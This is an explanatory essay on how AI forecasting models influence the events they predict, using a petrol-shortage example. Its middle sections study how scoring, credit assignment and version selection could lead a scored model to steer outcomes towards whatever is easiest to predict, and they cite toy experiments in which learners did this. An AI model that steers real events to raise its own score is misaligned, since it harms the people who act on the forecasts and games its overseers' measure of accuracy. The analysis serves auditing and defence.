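The first check is to trace each claim to its origin and group sources that share one. The port's report and its two summaries form one group and should triple the odds only once. If the writer of a summary also phoned the port and learned that the tanker had left, that fact belongs in a new group. Publication dates help show who copied whom, but a page can contain sentences added years after its date, as in El Lahib and colleagues' missile database. With 212 sources, it makes sense to begin with those that changed the answer most. These are easier to find when models give an updated probability with each search, as Afifi and colleagues ask theirs to do.

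The auditor should next rerun the forecast without the AI-written sources and without human-written pages that quote AI forecasts, which a detector of AI-written text won't catch. One rerun isn't enough, because answers from the same model can vary by ten points. With 32 runs of each version, a five-point difference would be twice its standard error. At FutureSearch's price of $8 a run, those 64 runs would cost $512. The auditor also needs to test removing the same number of randomly chosen pages, because having less to read can change the forecast.

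The third check is to compare answers with and without market prices. *TimeSeek* (2026), a benchmark of ten models, withholds prices to prevent anchoring. Afifi and colleagues block betting sites and their known mirrors, but a news article can still include the odds. If a forecaster's answer moves most of the way to the price after seeing it, the forecast largely repeats the market price and shouldn't count as a separate estimate.

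All of this requires a log of the text the forecaster read, as it stood at the time. Repeating the search later may not recover that text, because pages change. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also points out that even a date-limited search may rank old pages using newer knowledge. Logs can also show that a forecaster did not use a source available to it. In one of Afifi and colleagues' published runs, on whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran, the model could have looked up the market price but never did.

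### Using other forecasts as evidence

Removing all other forecasts would discard useful information. On 1,610 market questions, Alur and colleagues' system had a mean squared error of 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market price. A combination with about two-thirds of the weight on the price had an error of 0.106, lower than either alone. This worked partly because the researchers had hidden the price from the forecaster, so they knew they were counting it only once.

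The right weight depends on how much the errors overlap. If a forecaster typically misses the right probability by *a* points, the market misses it by *b* points, and their errors have correlation *r*, then the best weight on the forecaster is

```
(b² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)
```

If the forecaster's error is 10 points and the market price's is 8, the forecaster should get 39% of the weight when the errors are independent and 29% when their correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8 it should get none, because it adds nothing to the more accurate market price.

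Letting a language model choose the weights is risky. When Alur and colleagues asked one to merge ten forecasts, it did slightly worse than a plain average because it gave outliers too much weight. The supervisor that searched for the facts behind each disagreement did slightly better than the average. Fixed weights also go out of date, because *r* rises as more traders use the same models as the forecaster does, and weights from an earlier year will then count the models' shared forecast twice.

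## Whether scale gives a scored model a reason to steer events

The feedback described so far can occur without a model aiming for it. But developers train forecasting models by scoring their forecasts, and a forecast that makes an event easier to predict can improve the model's score.

The usual score is the squared error. If a model publishes a forecast p and the event then happens with probability q, the expected squared error is

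```
(p − q)²  +  q(1 − q)
```

Here (p − q)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. The unpredictability is 0.25 when q is 50% and 0.09 when q is 90%. If the forecast can't affect q, the best p is q. If it can, the model may also gain by pushing q towards 0% or 100%.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the score, and "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn that behaviour. An incentive to steer events is usually present for a model that answers 100,000 drivers about the same shortage. Whether training reveals it depends on which answers get credit for which scores.

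### Training on events that are already over

Most published methods use questions that have already resolved. Afifi and colleagues trained their model on more than 2,100 such questions from Polymarket and penalized its squared error. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the same penalty for a 14-billion-parameter model. A model's answers during such training can't affect whether last year's shortage happened, so changing one answer, or all 100,000, can only make the forecasts more or less accurate.

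However, this doesn't settle how the model will behave once people act on its answers. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that historical data contain no cases in which the model's prediction affected the outcome. A model that reports its best estimate and one that looks for the highest-scoring number would therefore do equally well in training. They see some reason to expect the first kind, because looking for the highest-scoring number takes extra calculation that doesn't improve the score on past questions.

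Instructions could decide whether a scored model has a reason to steer events. A prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) explains the scoring rule to the model and ends with "YOU HAVE TO MAXIMIZE YOUR SCORE." The model can obey only by being accurate when the question is about the past, but on a live question with many readers, a model that could work out its own influence might also obey by steering the outcome.

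### Credit for one answer or for all of them

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small open model on live events instead. Every evening the system gives the model 500 questions about the next day, and the model makes four attempts at each. The next evening the system looks up the outcomes, scores each attempt by its squared error and updates the model. Accuracy generally improved over eight days. The training loop doesn't show the answers to the public, so the model had no practical way to steer events.

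Suppose an operator used a similar loop for the answers it gives to 100,000 drivers. A basic version of the update, called a policy gradient, is

```
change in model  ∝  Σ  (score of answer i − baseline) × ∇ log π(answer i)
```

The sum runs over all the answers. π(answer i) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and ∇ log π is the change to the model's parameters that would make the answer more likely. The baseline is a typical score, so answers that score above it become more common.

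In this kind of training, each answer's score affects only the probability of that answer, so the average update depends on how changing one answer would change its own score while the other 99,999 stay fixed. If the response slope for all the answers together is s, the average update reflects only the per-answer slope, s/100,000.

Now suppose the operator gives every answer the average score of the whole batch:

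```
change in model  ∝  Σ  (average score of all answers − baseline) × ∇ log π(answer i)
```

The average update now depends on how the average score changes when all the answers change together, so the full slope s counts. More generally, if a share c of the answers get a common score, training stops pushing the forecast when

```
p − q  =  c × s × (p − 0.5)
```

unless the forecast reaches 0% or 100% first. In the earlier late-tanker example, the chance of a shortage is 60% after a forecast of 50%, and the response slope is 0.3. The table shows where training would settle.

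| Share of answers with a common score | Forecast | Chance of a shortage | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| a tenth | 64.9% | 64.5% | 0.229 |
| half | 68.2% | 65.5% | 0.227 |
| all | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

With separate credit, the forecast is within 0.0001 percentage points of the self-consistent one. A larger audience therefore weakens the incentive this training can reveal, even though it increases the model's combined influence.

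Han and colleagues' method probably removes most of the remaining incentive to steer events. It compares each attempt's score with the average for the four attempts at the same question. All four are scored against the same outcome, so if one attempt shifted that outcome slightly, all four scores would change by nearly the same amount and the comparison would largely cancel the change.

A model given credit for the whole batch can also learn to steer very slowly. A ten-point scatter between individual answers barely moves the average forecast, so by a rough calculation the push towards steering would take tens of millions of weeks to become as large as the noise. It would take a few hundred weeks if everyone got the same randomly drawn number each week. An operator that trained on hundreds of similar questions a day could reach that point within days.

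Credit can also spread across time. The objective in *AlphaBet* (2026) adds up a model's scores on one question over several forecast dates. Adding them up is harmless for the resolved questions the paper uses, but on live questions, an early forecast could get credit for making the event easier to predict later.

### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from an honest one

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a forecaster that knows how the outcome responds and publishes whatever forecast gives the best expected score. This corresponds to full credit for all the answers. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence. They prove that, for every such rule, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best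 score. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero.

They also limit how far apart the two can be. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability is at most the response slope, s, times the forecast's distance from 50%. For slopes between 0 and 1, the forecast's distance from the self-consistent forecast is at most 1/(1 − s) times that gap. The late-tanker example reaches both limits, with a gap of 7.5 points and a distance of 10.7 points.

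In their simulations, these limits were exact for slopes up to 0.5. Above that, the best forecast runs into 0% or 100%. For a straight-line response, the largest possible departures are:

| Response slope | Gap between forecast and resulting probability | Distance from the self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 points | 6 points |
| 0.3 | 15 points | 21 points |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 50 points |
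| 0.8 | 10 points | 50 points |
| 0.9 | 5 points | 50 points |

A forecaster with a slope of 0.9 could move an event from 50% to 95% with a forecast that is only five points off. An auditor who looked for steering by checking how often the forecasts came true would find less evidence of it at a slope of 0.9 than at 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average gap was 0.10 and the average distance from the self-consistent forecast was 0.15, both measured as straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. The strength of the influence explained only part of the variation (a correlation of about 0.3), and the location of the self-consistent forecast mattered more.

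A better scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, some rules bring the best forecast as close as desired to an honest one, but they make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee that the best forecast is this close to honest. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a related impossibility result but also gives a way to avoid it. The scorer can estimate the inaccuracy, (p − q)², separately and ignore the event's unpredictability, so the model gains nothing by steering. For a yes-or-no event, an unbiased estimate needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast. Two regions with separate petrol supplies could provide them, but a presidential election happens only once.

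Training that treats q as fixed while adjusting p can also produce honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such methods lead to self-consistent forecasts. Assigning credit separately to each of 100,000 answers comes very close to treating q as fixed.

### Keeping whichever model was most accurate

A developer can reward steering without training for it. Suppose two versions of a fuel model differ by accident. One always forecasts 50% and the other always 100%. As in an earlier example, a forecast of 50% comes true half the time and the response slope is 0.8. The developer keeps the version with the lower error.

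| How the developer compares them | Chance of a shortage | Error of the 50% version | Error of the 100% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version has its own regions | 50% and 90% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Each has half the drivers in every region | 70% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| The 100% version has four-fifths of the drivers in every region | 82% | 0.25 | 0.18 |

When each version has its own regions, the 100% version wins because it causes the shortages it predicts. When the versions share regions equally, its influence on the outcome affects both scores, and it loses. Giving whole regions the same version fixed interference in user tests, but a developer who then picks the more accurate version is selecting partly for aggregate influence.

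Competition between companies could have a similar effect, as the last row suggests. Once the 100% version has more than 62.5% of the drivers, it has the lower error even though everyone faces the same outcome. If drivers switch to the service with the better record, its lead will grow. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) includes economic competition among the ways steering could arise without a training step that rewards it.

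The speed of selection depends on the slope. At a slope of 0.8, with separate regions, the difference in error would reach two standard errors after 16 weeks. In the late-tanker example, where the slope is 0.3, a developer choosing between forecasts of 64.3% and 75% would need about 14,000 weeks. Before then, the better record would mostly reflect luck.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated selection of this kind in 2020. In one test, a learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for each. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable on the next step. A learner trained in the ordinary way, with credit only for the current step, did not exploit this. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best.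 The surviving learners often gave up accuracy on the current step to make the next step easier to predict, especially in large populations.

Selection was not always necessary. In a second test, based on the prisoner's dilemma, a learner could give up some immediate reward to get a larger reward next time. One standard method, meant to consider only the immediate reward, still learned to do this in three of five runs. Its successive choices were so similar that it credited the current choice with a benefit that came from the previous one. Answer-by-answer credit might fail in the same way if a model's answers today are a good guide to the earlier answers that influenced today's outcome.

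Moving the learners between copies of the environment greatly reduced the problem in both tests, but it didn't work well in the researchers' simulation of a news recommender. All these learners were tiny, and the researchers built the opportunities for steering into the environments. The experiments show that the mechanism exists but provide little evidence about how often it matters.

Hudson's more recent experiments also use a toy environment. Hudson scores each predictor by how much better it does than its rivals on the same outcome, so a more predictable outcome gives no predictor an advantage. Predictors trained this way didn't learn to manipulate. Those that had already learned to manipulate stopped faster and more completely than when Hudson merely removed the incentive.

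### Whether a predictor has to represent itself

Forum writers have debated whether a capable predictor would take its own influence into account without any of these incentives. *Predictors as Agents* argued that it would, because a powerful enough predictor would learn that its predictions affect what it later observes. To be accurate, it would have to make self-consistent predictions, and if several were available, it would pick the one on which it scored best. In the post's example, Bob asks an AI what his colleague Alice will do. If the AI predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she does. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. The AI would choose whichever outcome was easier to predict.

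The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model predicts a denouncement 70% of the time and support 30% of the time, and each prediction comes true. The new training data then contain the two outcomes in the same proportions, so training creates no pressure to change the mix, even if support is easier to predict. This reasoning works for a model trained to match its data, but it doesn't cover the case where a developer compares several models and keeps the most accurate.

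Others hold that a predictor need not represent itself. A learning algorithm treats facts about the model as ordinary data, and the model can't use its answer as an input before producing it. A stock analyst might check how investors will react to her column, but ordinary training doesn't require a model to take that extra step. The usual reply is that reusing its own machinery may be the simplest way for a model to predict AI systems like itself. Some of the disagreement also arose because one side had in mind training on fixed past data and the other had in mind training on live outcomes.

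For a model with many users, the question may matter less than it seems, because a predictor that can see its own past answers can reach self-consistent forecasts without any special knowledge of itself. Knowing about its influence or predicting well does not imply that a model will also choose among those forecasts by score.

Rubi and Johannes describe a way that crediting each answer separately could fail to protect against steering. A model might treat its answer to one driver as evidence of what its copies are telling the others. It would then compare 30% with 60% as if it were choosing for all 100,000 drivers, so its combined influence would affect its choice. Rubi and Johannes hope that training won't produce such a model, but it would give the same answers to past questions as any other model.

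### What is known about deployed models

No published study appears to show a deployed forecasting model steering events to improve its score, or to have tested for this properly. The public information about training is somewhat reassuring. Han and colleagues report that Mantic trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 historical questions, so its answers could not have affected the outcomes. They call their own system the first open one in which models learn directly from the outcomes of their predictions about the future. However, companies don't have to disclose how they train their models or choose which version to release.

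An auditor could test a model without waiting for real events by describing the late-tanker example, including how drivers respond, and asking the model what forecast to publish. An answer of 60% would suggest that the model had ignored its influence, 64.3% that it had honestly accounted for that influence, and 75% that it was maximising its score. Running the test with and without an instruction to maximise the score would show how much the prompt matters. The test would reveal only what the model does when someone spells out its influence. A model that answers 64.3% might still have gone through a selection process that favoured steering on questions where nobody had worked out the slope.

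## Putting the estimate together and reducing the influence

A forecast can lead drivers to empty the petrol stations whether or not training has given the model an incentive to steer events. An estimator can therefore work out the forecast's influence from what drivers do, without knowing why the model produced it.

### From a change in the forecast to a range

The estimator first has to define the change. Suppose the operator is deciding whether to show all its users a 60% or a 30% chance this week that the stations will run dry before Sunday. The quantity to estimate is then the aggregate influence of that choice on whether the stations run dry.

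The next step is to list everyone who can affect the event. Suppose the region has 400,000 drivers, of whom 100,000 ask this model and 40,000 ask a rival. The rest ask neither but can see a queue. A fuel wholesaler also uses the model and can send a tanker earlier than planned.

Reach among drivers is 25%, which the operator can get from its own records. Uptake is much harder to know, because the experiments on AI advice mostly measured beliefs. Suppose the estimator can say only that 5% to 30% of those who see the 60% forecast would each buy 30 extra litres:

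```
extra demand  =  drivers × reach × uptake × litres each

low:    400,000 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 30  =  150,000 litres
high:   400,000 × 0.25 × 0.30 × 30  =  900,000 litres
```

The stations have 500,000 litres to spare, so they run dry if uptake exceeds about 17%. The estimator can see which input matters most by varying one at a time and keeping the others at 100,000 readers, 20% uptake and 30 litres.

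| Input | Plausible range | Extra demand |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who see the forecast | 90,000 to 110,000 | 540,000 to 660,000 litres |
| Litres each buyer adds | 26 to 34 | 520,000 to 680,000 litres |
| Uptake | 5% to 30% | 150,000 to 900,000 litres |

Only uptake moves demand across the 500,000-litre line, so it is the next thing to measure, and a small user test would be enough. If the operator showed a 60% forecast to 1,500 drivers and a fifth of them stocked up, it could estimate uptake to within about two percentage points, provided hardly anyone in the comparison group also stocked up. The test would use less than 2% of the spare stock.

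The estimator then has to allow for the rival's forecast, which the operator doesn't control but which affects how much petrol is left. If each model gives 60% half the time and 30% otherwise, a correlation of 0.5 means that the rival also gives 60% in three-quarters of the weeks when this model does. The estimator also has to allow for queues. Suppose every four buyers draw in one more driver who hadn't seen any forecast.

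| What the estimate includes | Uptake at which the stations run dry | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| This model's users only | 17% | 53% |
| The wholesaler brings 100,000 litres forward | 20% | 40% |
| Queues draw in more drivers | 13% | 67% |
| The rival also gives 60% | 12% | 72% |
| Queues and the rival, but no extra tanker | 9.5% | 82% |
| All three | 11% | 74% |

(The last column treats every uptake between 5% and 30% as equally likely.)

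The last step is to account for the loops through later models. No developer will train a successor before Sunday, so the training loop adds nothing to this week's estimate. A citation loop could add to it, because the rival may find the 60% forecast in a search and repeat it. That would make the rows with the rival more likely.

Over several years, the training loop can matter more. Suppose a tanker is late in five of the weeks each model is in use, and each successor has a 30% chance of repeating its predecessor's mistaken 60%. The mistake then affects about seven late-tanker weeks on average, instead of five. If the chance of repeating it is 80%, it affects 25.

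By this estimate, publishing 60% instead of 30% adds 150,000 to 900,000 litres of demand from the model's own users and raises the chance of a shortage this week from almost zero to between 40% and 82%. A user test could narrow this wide range a lot. If the test showed an uptake of 7%, there would be no shortage in any row of the table, while 25% would mean a shortage in every row. If it showed 15%, the estimator would need to find out about the queues and the wholesaler.

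### Two common mistakes

Measuring the effect of one answer and multiplying it by the number of users leaves out part of the combined influence. At 20% uptake, this shortcut gives 600,000 litres but omits the 150,000 litres bought by people who saw the queues.

Multiplying one answer's effect by the number of answers works worse for the chance of a shortage. Suppose the estimator knows only that the spare stock is between 400,000 and 600,000 litres, with every value equally likely. When demand has already reached 500,000 litres, one more answer of 60% adds 6 litres, so it has a 0.003% chance of being the one that empties the stations. Multiplying that by 100,000 answers gives 300%, which is impossible. Answers that add to demand while it is still below 400,000 litres have no chance of emptying the stations. The estimator should instead calculate the outcome with every answer at 30% and again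 with every answer at 60%, then take the difference.

Another mistake is treating several providers as independent. Suppose ten providers each serve 10,000 of the drivers, and each gives 60% in half of all weeks. At 20% uptake, the stations run dry only if at least nine of the ten give 60%. If the providers are independent, this happens in about 1% of weeks. If they all give the same answer half the time and are independent otherwise, the correlation between any two is 0.5, and the stations run dry in about 26% of weeks.

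### Conditional forecasts

An operator can avoid predicting the drivers' reaction by giving a forecast for each possible reaction. For example, it could say that the stations will almost certainly stay open if drivers buy as usual, and almost certainly run dry if one in five buys 30 extra litres. Forecasts of global temperature under different pollution scenarios work the same way.

Boeken and colleagues use a simplified Covid example to show the advantage of forecasting the outcome under each policy. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and many cases follow only if there is no distancing. No single probability of many cases can be right, but the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does.

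They also prove that, when only a diagram of what causes what is known, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist if and only if the stated conditions block every path in the diagram between the forecast and the outcome. In the fuel example, a condition about drivers' purchases leaves one path open, because the forecast can also affect the stations through the wholesaler.

A common cause can open another path. For example, a late tanker both worries drivers and reduces supply. Heavy buying after a low forecast suggests that drivers have noticed the late tanker, whereas heavy buying after a high forecast may only be a reaction to the forecast. The chance of a shortage given the same purchases therefore depends on which forecast the operator published. Also conditioning on deliveries would close both paths.

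However, the theorem is about whether forecasts are correct, and correct forecasts can still have a large influence. A driver who reads that the stations will run dry if one in five people stock up may decide to fill up before the others do. The theorem gives no reason to expect lower uptake for a conditional forecast like this than for a plain one.

Conditional forecasts also have a practical drawback, since AI systems have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They are also hard to score, because only one of the conditions comes about. In another of Boeken and colleagues' examples, a decision-maker chooses between two options, with a 50% and a 25% chance of success, and takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely claims that the better option has only a 20% chance has an expected squared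 error of 0.19, because the decision-maker takes the other option and nobody tests the false claim. One remedy is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision-maker does. This works for one decision-maker with known aims, but it is hard to apply to 100,000 drivers.

### Publishing a number that comes true

The operator could instead look for a self-consistent forecast. At 20% uptake, there are two. If the model forecasts a shortage probability near 0%, nobody buys extra petrol, and if it forecasts one near 100%, the stations run out. Either forecast would make the model look accurate, but the operator would determine whether there was a shortage by choosing between them. So this measure corrects the forecast without removing its influence.

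*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) offers a way to make that choice openly. It describes a kind of model that takes a situation and a proposed forecast, and estimates the probability of the outcome if someone publishes that forecast. An operator could use such a model to find the forecast that would come true and the forecast that would lead to the fewest shortages, then choose between them.

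Kim and Perdomo prove that an algorithm can learn such a model from records of randomly assigned forecasts, without assuming that people's reactions are linear or take any other simple form. But in their setting, each forecast affects only the person it is about, such as a forecast of a pupil's chance of graduating. For petrol, the operator would have to assign forecasts at random to whole regions, and some of those forecasts would cause shortages.

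### Releasing the forecast in stages or later

If the operator shows the 60% forecast to half the drivers on Monday and the other half on Thursday, and a delivery on Wednesday restores the spare stock, each half can draw on the full 500,000 litres. The uptake needed for a shortage then rises from 17% to 33%, which is above the estimator's range. Staging the release wouldn't help if there were no delivery in between, or if the forecast were about an election, when almost everyone acts on the same day.

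Staging also gives the later group time to see what the earlier group does. Hüning and Meub (2016) study this kind of problem in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, using a two-period model where people no longer act simultaneously and the effects of the information can multiply. In the fuel example, queues on Tuesday could send drivers to the stations before they have seen any forecast.

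Delaying the forecast has a different advantage, because people's choices can reveal what they know before the forecast outweighs it. Suppose each driver has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and drivers decide one after another. Each sees the earlier choices and follows their own clue unless those choices outweigh it. Latecomers are then right about 84% of the time. If everyone first sees a public forecast that is right 71% of the time, it outweighs any single clue, so everyone follows it. Their choices reveal nothing about their clues, and latecomers are right only 71% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes this effect for a public signal only slightly more accurate than each private one, and adds that a sufficiently accurate signal can still improve the result.

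The cost of waiting is obvious for petrol, since a warning that arrives after the stations have run dry is useless.

### Telling fewer people, or giving varied answers

Withholding the forecast from a random half of the drivers also raises the uptake needed for a shortage to 33%, as long as they don't hear about it from the other half. The effect can be larger when people care about matching one another. In the model of public forecasts used for central banks, suppose only a share P of people see the forecast. The average weight on it across everyone becomes

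```
P × α / (α + β(1 − rP))
```

where α and β are again the precisions of the public forecast and each private estimate, and r is the wish to match others. With equal precisions and r = 0.5, halving the audience cuts the average weight from 0.67 to 0.29, a fall of 57%. It falls by more than half because the people who see the forecast know that others haven't, and so rely on it less.

Adding separate random noise to each person's copy of the forecast can have the same effect. In this example, the noise would need twice the variance of the forecast's error. *Reducing Overreaction to Central Banks' Disclosures* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2014) tested both methods in a laboratory game. Both reduced overreaction, though by less than the theory predicts.

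Economists disagree about which method is better. *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2008) concludes that a central bank should always be as precise as possible but should sometimes tell only part of the public. In their 2011 working paper, Baeriswyl and Cornand preferred telling everyone something less clear, because the media quickly spread important news and keeping it from some people is unfair.

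The case for adding noise is weaker for a forecasting model than in the laboratory, because noise works only if users know about it and discount the answers. Users who take each answer at face value will buy about as much petrol in total as before, unless their reactions have a threshold. It is easier to withhold a private answer from some people than a central bank's statement, but one screenshot could spread the answer.

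The same working paper gives a formula for the best audience size. With equal precisions, the formula gives 89% of people at r = 0.75 and everyone at r = 0.5. So the theory gives little support for keeping many people uninformed if the forecast is good. But this version of the formula minimises each person's error, and a shortage depends on the total, so a smaller audience could still be right for petrol.

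A group without a forecast is also useful for measurement. Fybish and Susnjak describe this method for hospitals, where a model's developers can retrain it on patients whose care it didn't influence. They warn of an ethical problem, because some of those patients may miss a treatment the model would have recommended. Drivers without a forecast would face a similar but smaller harm, since they could be stranded in a shortage that others saw coming. Because a petrol shortage is a shared outcome, the group without a forecast would have to be a whole region.

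### Labelling forecasts and leaving them out of training

Labels on AI forecasts would let developers exclude those forecasts from training data. This could break part of the loop through successor models, though it wouldn't change a forecast's effect on this week's petrol. In the earlier example, if every copy of the forecast kept its label, the mistake would affect five late-tanker weeks instead of seven. Many copies would lose the label, because a journalist who quotes "60%" is unlikely to copy it too.

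The closest evidence is the filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining*, which suggests that removing text can change a successor, but that experiment didn't involve forecasts.

Labels also don't remove altered outcomes from the data, because a shortage that the forecast caused will still be in the official records. Excluding old forecasts also discards some useful information that the successor can't get elsewhere.

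### More providers

Competition can in theory remove a firm's performative power completely. Hardt and colleagues prove this for two firms that offer perfect substitutes. In their model, which resembles lending, each firm accepts applicants above a cutoff score, and applicants work to raise their scores if acceptance is worth the effort. A monopolist can raise its cutoff and make people work harder. With two identical firms, applicants go to whichever has the lower cutoff, so both firms lower theirs until going further would lose them money. If one then raises its cutoff, its applicants go to the other firm and behave as before.

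The proof assumes that people can compare the offers and switch immediately. Drivers can't easily do this with forecasts, because they don't know which one is better until the week is over. Even if each provider has zero power, the providers can still have influence together, since they may all give 60%.

Hardt and colleagues point out that firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly. Shared errors could have a similar effect without any agreement. On Spiro's 568 questions, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini overestimated the probability of events by an average of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Spiro suggests that the models' errors may be alike because their training data overlap and their architectures and fine-tuning on human feedback are similar. A driver who switched between these three models would have kept getting forecasts that tended to be too high, though newer models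 may have different biases.

How much a new provider helps therefore depends on how much its forecasts differ from the others. In the ten-provider example, the stations would run dry in 50% of weeks with one provider, 26% with ten providers with a correlation of 0.5, and 1% with ten independent providers. A provider that builds on the same frontier model as its rivals adds little protection.

Alternatives that aren't forecasting models can also reduce the model's influence. In Hardt and colleagues' model, even a monopolist's power has a limit that depends on how much better its service is than the alternatives. If a public body published the stations' stock levels every day, drivers would have less reason to rely on anyone's forecast.

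### What to log and what to ask for

Most of these measures need records that the operator can't recreate later.

| What the operator should record | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| The forecast each user saw, with the time and region | Reach, and how alike the answers were |
| Any random choice between forecasts, and the probability of each | How the outcome responds to the forecast |
| What a sample of consenting users did next | Uptake |
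| The outcome, and outside events such as late tankers | Whether the forecast or something else caused the outcome |
| The text of the pages that the model read | Citation loops |
| The outputs and outcomes used in training, and the reasons for choosing each version | Loops through successors, and any reward for steering |

Keeping all this for every question would be expensive and would intrude on users' privacy, so the operator needs a way to choose which questions require it. Fybish and Susnjak suggest rating a model's influence on its environment, and the consequences of that influence, as low, medium or high. For a forecasting service, it would make sense to rate each question separately. An operator can make the rating less subjective by comparing the largest plausible reaction with the margin. With 100,000 drivers, that reaction is 900,000 litres, which exceeds the spare stock of 500,000,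 so the question needs full records. With 10,000 drivers, it is 90,000 litres, and a count of users may be enough.

Passive records still won't always separate the model's influence from other changes. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method that can, but it requires the operator to misclassify some cases on purpose. Randomising between two defensible forecasts, such as 45% and 50%, would do less harm, though the results would apply only near that range.

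An outside auditor should first ask which change the operator's estimate refers to, because an operator can truthfully report a negligible effect per answer even if the combined effect is large. The auditor should then ask which questions have the most users relative to the number of people who can affect the event, and request the full results of any user tests. Those results should include the share of people in each region who got each forecast, because comparing two groups in the same market can hide a shortage that affects both. Counts by region are enough for much of this work, so the auditor rarely needs to read users' conversations.

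The auditor should also ask every large provider the same questions and compare the answers, which no operator can do from its own logs. Suppose three operators each report that their forecasts added 250,000 litres of demand in the same week. Each figure is half the spare stock, but the total of 750,000 litres is enough to empty the stations.
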